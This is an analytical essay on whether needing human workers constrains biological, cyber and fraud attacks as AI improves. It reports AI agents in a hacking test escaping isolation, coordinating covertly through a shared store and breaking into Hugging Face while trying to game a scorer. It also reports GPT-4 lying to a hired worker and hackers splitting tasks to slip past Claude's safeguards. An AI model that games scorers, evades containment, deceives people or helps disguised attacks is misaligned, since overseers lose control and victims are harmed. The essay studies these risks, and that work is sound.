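The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, mostly after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000. It built large production plants. In 1979, a leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

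Hardly any of these workers told the outside world. The first senior scientist to do so defected to Britain in 1989. If 40,000 workers had each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the programme, about 400 would have done so. But many staff knew only their own part of the work, and the state watched them closely.

Lack of skill was a more serious obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, concludes that bioweapons programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. Her earlier article of the same name puts much of the blame on management and organisation. Scientists need tacit knowledge, and they get much of it from colleagues. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, finds that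 money, recipes and equipment weren't enough without the staff's accumulated experience.

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy makes the skill shortage worse because it stops knowledge from spreading. A team of 20 has 190 pairs of people who could learn from each other. If the leader splits the team into four groups of five that never meet, only 40 pairs remain. The split reduces the chance that any one person can reveal the whole plan, but it also makes the team worse at the work.

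The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s appear to have caused no casualties. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes the cult as the only group until then that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) attributes the failure to delusion, a short attention span, bungling and possibly sabotage. If someone did sabotage the work, a single member of the team may have done more to stop it than the police.

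Aum did succeed with a chemical weapon. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led interviews with cult members, explained the difference by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". His team also concluded that persistence had mattered a great deal, so a more patient group might have got further with biology.

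These cases are poor evidence of what a single expert can do. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had prepared them alone, although a later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the scientist needed no helpers and had gained the necessary skills in an ordinary career.

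In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people rely too much on this barrier and that the simplest route to misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and together have about 60 years of laboratory experience. Their argument is compatible with much of what Ouagrham-Gormley found, because a state that wants a reliable military weapon has a much harder task than an attacker who would settle for something crude. The Soviet programme's disappointments are therefore only weak evidence that a crude attack would fail.

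### A trial with 153 novices

The best test of whether AI can make up for missing laboratory training is a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

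Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group.

The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety but no techniques, and set goals without explaining how to reach them. The participants also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

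| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for the core sequence by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

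Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. They estimated the probability that AI helps at about 86%.

### What a null result can show

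The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.4%. Even if AI tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

A standard approximation gives the number of people each group would need:

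$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. With success rates of 6.6% and 12.4%, each group needs about 315 people, four times as many as the trial had.

The trial is better evidence of how hard the work is than of how much AI helps. Forecasters expected about 21 people in the AI group to complete the core sequence, and only four did. But they expected AI to multiply the success rate by $27/12=2.25$, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for that sequence. They were clearly too optimistic about novices in both groups, but they may have been right about how much AI helps.

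The pooled estimate is more precise because it also uses the easier tasks, but including them makes it less relevant to the hard ones. The same model estimates that AI makes people only 1.32 times as likely to complete the whole core sequence. Cubing 1.42 would overstate this benefit at 2.9, probably in part because the same people tend to succeed at every task.

Completing the tasks also fell far short of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants worked half days and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could continue for years.

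The internet group's results are less reassuring about tacit knowledge than the headline. Five of its members completed the core sequence without AI or a teacher. More than half of the group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn than biologists assume.

### Bad advice or untrained hands

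It matters why most of the novices failed. A more accurate chatbot wouldn't help much if they lacked the manual skill, but the next generation of models could help a lot if the problem was bad advice from the chatbots.

Bad advice was at least part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers.

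Other evidence from the trial suggests that people needed to see the work done. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. The camera and earpiece that Cotra imagines for manual workers might help, because the AI could watch people work and correct them.

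Novices may also fail to get the best out of a model. On a test of practical virology questions, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%. The latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times. Those models may have been newer than the ones the novices used, so novices' mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap.

AI seems to help novices more at a computer than at a laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as a group with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. That figure measures correct answers, while the 1.42 from Active Site's trial measures completed laboratory tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable.

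There doesn't seem to be a published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest is a small paper-based test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company. It compared plans that novices made using an early version of Reflection's model, Beam, with plans made using Kimi K3, a competing model. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledged the small sample and a significant outlier. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because a small comparison between two models can easily miss a benefit that both provide. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

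Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that better tools will remove the barrier because, in her view, new technologies, including AI, create problems that take new kinds of expertise to solve (summarised in George Mason University, 2024). The trial's participants had this difficulty, since they couldn't tell when a model was wrong. But the argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes, because novices have less need to judge advice that is correct.

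### Why experts gain more

AI developers now worry about experts as well as novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) assessed its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 against two thresholds. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

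As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says this is hard to judge with full confidence. The classification doesn't mean that novices have succeeded with the model's help. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models did. It thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

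Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a two-day exercise about protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that a typical team's plan would have taken about 72 working days without AI.

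Six teams are too few to show that generalists with AI are better than specialists. If all six teams were equally good, generalist teams would still take the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The graders' estimate of the time saved is probably more informative, although it rests on their judgement.

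In another trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. The non-experts said the model gave them moderate to high help with most stages, and the least help with acquisition and production. Every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model was too optimistic, missed how errors build up over a long project, and sometimes carried out a flawed request after noticing the flaw.

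An expert is more likely to notice these mistakes. Suppose a project has $k$ steps, the model's advice at each step is right with probability $r$, and the user spots and corrects a mistake with probability $d$. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the project, the chance of getting through with sound advice is

$$P=\bigl(r+(1-r)d\bigr)^k$$

The table shows the result for 20 steps, with invented figures for how often each user catches a mistake.

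| The model's advice is right | Novice who catches 20% of mistakes | Expert who catches 90% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 19% | 82% |
| 98% of the time | 72% | 96% |

With the less accurate model, the expert is over four times as likely as the novice to finish with sound advice. The more accurate model removes most of this gap, but the novice still has to do the work by hand. If they carry out each step correctly 95% of the time, their overall chance of success rises from 7% to 26% with the more accurate model, and even perfect advice couldn't raise it above 36%. Real projects allow second attempts, which would raise all these figures.

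An expert team also starts with skilled hands, equipment and experience of failed experiments. It may lack only one specialist. Without AI, it would have to find that person and trust them with the secret. Using AI instead leaves one fewer person who could refuse or report the plan, but in a small team this makes little difference. AI would mainly help such a team by supplying the missing skill.

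Anthropic also believes that a highly capable state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. Such a state would probably already have biologists, so the attackers most likely to get around the safeguards may be the ones least short of skilled workers.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the same division between a public model with extra biology safeguards and a restricted one. Anthropic again decided that its model fell short of CB-2. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed, but criticised Anthropic for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts and for not seeking an independent check of its biological and chemical findings. With so few experts, one or two who were unusually strict or generous could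 change the conclusion.

WDBO reports that Anthropic, in a review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, found unnamed users trying to use AI models for research that could have led to biological weapons. These attempts are not evidence that the users had the skill to carry out the work.

### Laboratories that do the work for a customer

A person without laboratory skills could instead have a machine do the work. Cloud laboratories are highly automated, and customers control them over the internet by specifying an experiment in software. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) discusses them as a new challenge for export controls meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons. Cloud laboratories are still few, according to *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a forum post that warns against exaggerating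 the danger.

AI can now control some of this equipment. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments in a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The number of experiments is weak evidence of the range of work the laboratory could do, because a robot can run thousands of small variations of one experiment.

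In November 2026, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a description of AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, and Turner notes that they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work.

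Developers are also trying to automate the interpretation of results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which are much harder to interpret than the tidy charts in published papers. But an AI system with a perfect score could still depend on people for physical tasks such as restocking freezers and unblocking machines.

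Automated laboratories still depend on skilled people, but the customer doesn't have to be one of them. The laboratory's staff have a chance to refuse the work, but a technician who keeps machines running for hundreds of customers may not know what most of the experiments are for, so deciding which customers and experiments to accept matters more. A provider can check who a customer is and whether the work makes sense for their organisation, and ask a biologist to review anything unusual.

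This check needn't take many people. If a provider received 5,000 orders a day and a biologist spent half an hour on each of the most worrying 1%, the reviews would take 25 hours of work a day, enough for three or four people. Providers might still cut corners, because each pays for its own reviewers while all of society benefits from their caution. The reviewers also need the authority to reject a profitable order.

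Screening is patchy even among the companies that make DNA to order. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that screening has become central to policy in places such as the United States, the European Union and Britain, but that many providers elsewhere have no explicit duty to screen. Screening gives much less protection if a customer rejected by one provider can order from another that is less careful.

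An attacker who owned an automated laboratory would have no outside reviewer to get past, but would need people to build and maintain it. A misaligned AI without a laboratory would have to pose as a customer or find a person to order for it. Checking that a real person is accountable for each order would make posing as a customer harder, but a willing or deceived helper could still pass the check.

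## Hacking and fraud, where little human labour is still needed

Hackers and online fraudsters do nearly all their work at a computer, so they aren't held back by a lack of hands-on training, as the novices in Active Site's laboratory were. Until recently, though, they still needed a lot of people.

### A gang with a payroll

Conti was a ransomware group that broke into organisations' computers, locked their files and demanded money to unlock them. *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic analysis of the group's leaked chats and payments, says it attacked thousands of organisations, including hospitals and food providers, and ranked among the top three such groups in 2020 and 2021.

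Conti ran much like an ordinary small company. According to Krebs on Security (2022), employees worked five days a week, on staggered shifts so that someone was always available to fix problems or negotiate with victims. They were paid twice a month, and most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. The security company Varonis examined a leaked message about salaries that lists five teams, four of which had 97 members in total. At $1,500 a month each, those 97 people would have cost about $1.7 million a year. Some employees wrote code, while others did routine IT work such as maintaining servers and registering domains, according to Check Point Research.

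The group recruited through ordinary Russian job sites and headhunters as well as criminal forums. Some recruits didn't realise at first that the work was illegal, according to The Cyber Post. Many found the work boring, and it-sa 365 (2022) reports that turnover was so high that the human resources department was constantly looking for replacements.

Needing about a hundred people therefore made Conti more expensive to run and easier to expose, but didn't prevent it from operating. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked the group's chats in February 2022, after Conti sided with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. A gang of three people with AI systems would have had far fewer conversations to leak.

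### The scam compounds

Online fraud employs many more people than ransomware. At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across South-East Asia, according to a UN human rights office report summarised by UN News (2026). Many are prisoners, and UN Geneva (2026) says that traffickers had brought victims from 66 countries into scam centres by March 2025. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* gave an earlier estimate that scammers might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. That estimate and the 300,000 figure cover different groups of people and different countries, so they don't show that the industry has grown.

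UN News also puts the industry's revenue in the Mekong region, where most of the compounds are, at more than $43.8 billion a year. Dividing this by 300,000 gives about $146,000 per worker. Both figures are rough, but a business that earns anywhere near that much per worker, while paying them little or nothing, can afford many guards.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of what the workers do. It studies romance scams, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks and then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 others, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

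Junior workers look for targets, drop the ones who seem poor or suspicious, and win the trust of the rest, largely by copying and pasting from scripts. They must then hand the target over to a senior colleague, who takes the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did these junior jobs. Gressel and colleagues consider the jobs easy to automate because the work is repetitive, scripted and entirely in text. The other 13%, about 39 people, ran the division, took victims' money, laundered it and maintained the technology.

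The claim that AI could replace these workers, who make up 87% of the staff, is a judgement rather than a measurement. If it is right, a workforce of 300 would shrink to 39. At the hypothetical 1% refusal rate used earlier, the chance that nobody refuses or reports would rise from 5% to 68%.

A single report does little damage to a scam compound, because its managers arrange protection from the local authorities. Workers are more useful as witnesses over the long run. Survivors sketched floor plans for researchers, and similar testimony helped the researchers identify more than 500 suspected sites. A scam that used chatbots instead of workers would leave no such witnesses, and it wouldn't need a compound that police could raid.

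### An AI that makes friends

Scammers already use AI every day. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about it from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT, mostly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

That reason probably won't last. Suppose a program sends 50 messages a day to each of 30 targets, and has to read 5,000 words of instructions and past messages before writing each one. It would read 7.5 million words a day. At $3 per million words, this would cost about $22, which may well be more than a captive worker's food and guards cost. At the 15 cents per million words used earlier for a small model, it would cost just over a dollar.

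To find out whether an AI could also win people's trust, the researchers had volunteers chat by text with two partners, one human and one AI, for seven days. They told the volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online and didn't mention the AI. The AI ran on models from early 2025 or earlier, with added software that split up its messages, inserted typing errors and delayed its replies. The human partners came from the researchers' university and had six hours of training based on real scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

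Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. They also reported significantly more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The difference in installations is somewhat uncertain because only ten people installed the app the AI recommended and four installed the one the human recommended. Each volunteer met both partners, so the appropriate test counts only those who complied with one partner and not the other. On a standard two-sided test, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps. The result for trust is stronger, but the human partners weren't professional scammers and had less reason to be attentive than captive scam workers, who can be beaten for missing quotas.

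The trial therefore suggests that AI is good enough at this work for an employer of scammers, though it doesn't establish that AI is better than a real scammer. More encouragingly, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which partner was the AI once they knew there was one. The researchers put this down to hindsight, but it may also mean that warning people beforehand would protect some of them.

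Cheap conversation would change who is worth cheating. If a conversation costs $c$ and a fraction $p$ of targets eventually pay, a scammer makes money only when the average paying victim loses more than

$$v=\frac{c}{p}$$

If a scam costs $100 per target and one target in 200 pays, each paying victim has to lose at least $20,000 for the scammer to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $5 per target, a loss of $1,000 is enough. Today's scammers drop poorer targets early to save their workers' time, so the need for labour protects some of these people, though it has never stopped the industry.

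### An espionage campaign with a few supervisors

In September 2025, Anthropic caught hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed that a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

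People chose the targets and approved the step from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that ratio, one person could supervise 20 to 30 such jobs at a time.

The campaign probably took more human work than this implies. Anthropic can only see what people do with Claude, and based its estimate on the speed and pattern of their requests. Somebody also had to build the software that coordinated the attack, and the hackers seem to have passed their access on to other teams afterwards. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its findings carefully. Anthropic regards these errors as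 an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The hackers had to deceive Claude, much as Conti deceived some of its recruits. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they broke the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. This worked for a while, but Anthropic eventually detected them from the volume of their activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

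A company that hosts an AI model can report some of the crimes that a gang's own staff might otherwise have reported, and may do so more reliably, since it has no share in the proceeds. But it can't see what attackers do with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Scams are also hard to recognise. When Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' content filters on 250 invented romance-scam conversations, the filters identified none of them, because the messages were simply friendly.

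### Twenty hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial scouting to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

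A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, aimed at industrial control systems. In February, the institute had estimated from a separate set of shorter tasks that the length of task models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

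A success rate of three in ten would be poor for an employee, but an attacker can run the model again. If ten attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, the probability of at least one success would be $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which real attackers first have to obtain. The institute therefore says it can't tell whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

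### An intrusion with no human attacker

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered a break-in to its systems. The intruders were AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. Some agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and some then reached the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and about 700 of them took part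 in the attack.

No person directed the agents. OpenAI describes their actions as unintended and reports that they picked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material relevant to their tests. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents also managed one another, which Conti had paid people to do. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, which often delegated parts of those jobs.

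The LessWrong version of METR's report describes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join the attack. Its refusal made no practical difference because hundreds of other agents were still working.

METR's counts are approximate. Three investigators, one of them Ajeya Cotra, had six days at OpenAI to review over a thousand very long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing some of the activity. But the most relevant finding here, that no human hacker was in charge, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

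The agents still depended on people in another way, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could turn them off. It had shut down all work with that family of models by 29 July. Criminals running similar agents on their own hardware wouldn't shut them down, and a misaligned AI that had copied itself elsewhere would be harder to find. The damage was also limited. The intruders reached internal data and passwords, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models and datasets.

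### What still takes a person

The need for a human to choose the target is the weakest remaining constraint. In the espionage campaign, the hackers chose the targets themselves because they wanted particular secrets, but the agents at OpenAI did not need a human to choose. This need hardly limits misuse, because whoever wants the attack can name the target.

Getting the money is harder to automate. Gressel and colleagues found that gangs leave the final stage of a romance scam to their most skilled staff, who have to improvise when a victim becomes suspicious. They expect humans to keep doing this stage. Insiders explained that a mistake at this point wastes weeks of work, but that reason for using humans will weaken if AI comes to make fewer mistakes than the staff. Gressel and colleagues also found that senior people handle the laundering. This may need humans for longer, because turning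 stolen cryptocurrency into cash or property usually requires accounts in the names of real people, who can be arrested or keep the money for themselves.

Many harmful plans don't require money laundering. Spying and sabotage, for example, need not produce any proceeds to launder. An AI that only wanted more computing power could buy it from any supplier that accepted cryptocurrency and asked few questions.

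Some computers aren't connected to the internet, so someone has to carry the attack to them in person. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and a person is widely thought to have carried it inside, knowingly or not. An attack like this needs only one helper, but that helper must have access to a guarded building. The AI Security Institute's tests don't cover this problem because they start with the attacker already inside the network.

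Attackers also have difficulty causing lasting physical damage remotely when staff can run the equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did after the 2015 attack on their grid. Automating the attack does not remove this protection.

### Whether defenders are now short of people

Attackers who need fewer people can attack more often, and somebody has to deal with each attack. In the Hugging Face case, the shortage that mattered was of people to notice what was happening and act on it.

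OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the software store as a message board, and said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the store offline and fixed several weaknesses, but security managers didn't grasp the importance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

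More alarms wouldn't have helped much with this. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer it uses in its products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The reviewer might have helped if it could have halted the agents by itself. If it had only notified the people on call, they might have decided again that the test could continue.

Hugging Face used AI both to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it. Its models went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Safeguards meant to make attackers do their own work had briefly kept the defenders from using AI for this analysis,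 while the agents in the attack had no such restriction.

Hugging Face's staff still had to do much of the rest, working around the clock to close the holes, rebuild machines and replace passwords. Suppose an incident takes 100 hours of staff time, half of it spent reading records, and AI makes the reading ten times faster. Each incident then takes 55 hours, but if the number of attacks doubles, the total rises to 110. The time needed for repairs and decisions still limits how many incidents staff can handle, and faster analysis alone doesn't reduce it.

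This calculation leaves out one advantage defenders have, which is that a good repair blocks every later attack through the same hole, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. The AI Security Institute says that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find weaknesses. An organisation that finds its weaknesses before attackers do can repair them during working hours, so automation could reduce the number of emergencies as well as the time each one takes.

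Defenders' labour currently seems scarcer than attackers', at least in the first days of an attack. Most of the evidence comes from two companies with unusual expertise in AI, whereas a hospital or a small water company has fewer people to call on at a weekend. One reader of Hugging Face's account asked whether small organisations could do the same analysis without expensive hardware. Another replied that a few small machines would be enough, but somebody would still have to know how to use them.

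The shortage may be worst among the people who write the fixes. Much widely used software depends on one or two volunteers, and AI can report weaknesses to them faster than they can check the reports. Attackers can also pressure a tired maintainer directly, which may be easier than finding a flaw in the code.

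## AI systems that recruit people

The main objection to the idea that needing people limits what AI can do is that a misaligned AI could try to hire, persuade, deceive or coerce people to do any job it couldn't do itself. An attacker who wears down a software maintainer does something similar, by getting a person to do a job that the attack needs.

### Hiring

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

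A researcher operated the website for GPT-4 and gave it hints, though people often tell this story as if the model had hired someone on its own. The test is better evidence that a model would lie to a worker when lying helped, and that the worker had no good way to check.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people without a researcher's help. An agent can use it to search for people, post a job, choose an applicant, check proof of the work and release payment, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that by hiring people this way, an agent gains the use of all their physical abilities, including to commit crimes.

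A great many people have offered to work through RentAHuman. The site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and its homepage claimed 787,000 profiles by December. But there is very little work for them. Mehta and Deshkumar collected every public listing on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) and found 303. The homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", its word for paid tasks, but that figure matched the number of places for workers. A single listing could offer 500 places to people willing to follow a social media account.

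Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting totals for the number of places filled, which imply that workers filled either 0.8% or about 2.4% of places. Their application totals also conflict, but every combination of their figures gives at least 100 applications per filled place.

The market was larger by 31 May, when *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 listings, nearly all on RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. After YeckehZaare removed promotional posts and people advertising their own services, 779 listings offered a task, and only 72 of these came from accounts labelled as agents or bots. Those accounts used just 20 different names. Two rival sites were almost empty in both May and August. These figures count adverts, so the number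 of completed tasks is probably much smaller.

It is also unclear how many requests came from an AI acting on its own. A person can write a program that posts adverts, so automated posting doesn't prove that an AI was acting independently. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through RentAHuman's interface for software, and one account had posted 20, typically 28 seconds apart. A few listings do look like errands for an AI. An agent called Clawdia requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another system paid people to phone a public library and send the answers straight back to its software.

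WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself on the site for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

RentAHuman has roughly 800 profiles for every listing, so it has plenty of willing workers. It lacks AI agents with money and a reason to spend it. The small volume of trade is therefore weak evidence that an AI with both would struggle to recruit people.

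AI systems have also hired staff for ordinary jobs. Andon Labs, a safety start-up, leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers and that another of the company's agents recruited a barista for a café. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the shop's staff greet customers and restock the shelves, while Luna handles prices, stock and suppliers.

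Luna was a poor manager. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, and it lost the staff rota the day after opening. It also wrote an attendance policy and forgot it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy.

Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. Luna's dependence on a human company matters more. Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employs the staff and reviewed the dismissal. Luna could hire people easily because Andon Labs had lent it a name, a bank account and legal standing. A misaligned AI acting alone would have to borrow, steal or fake each of these.

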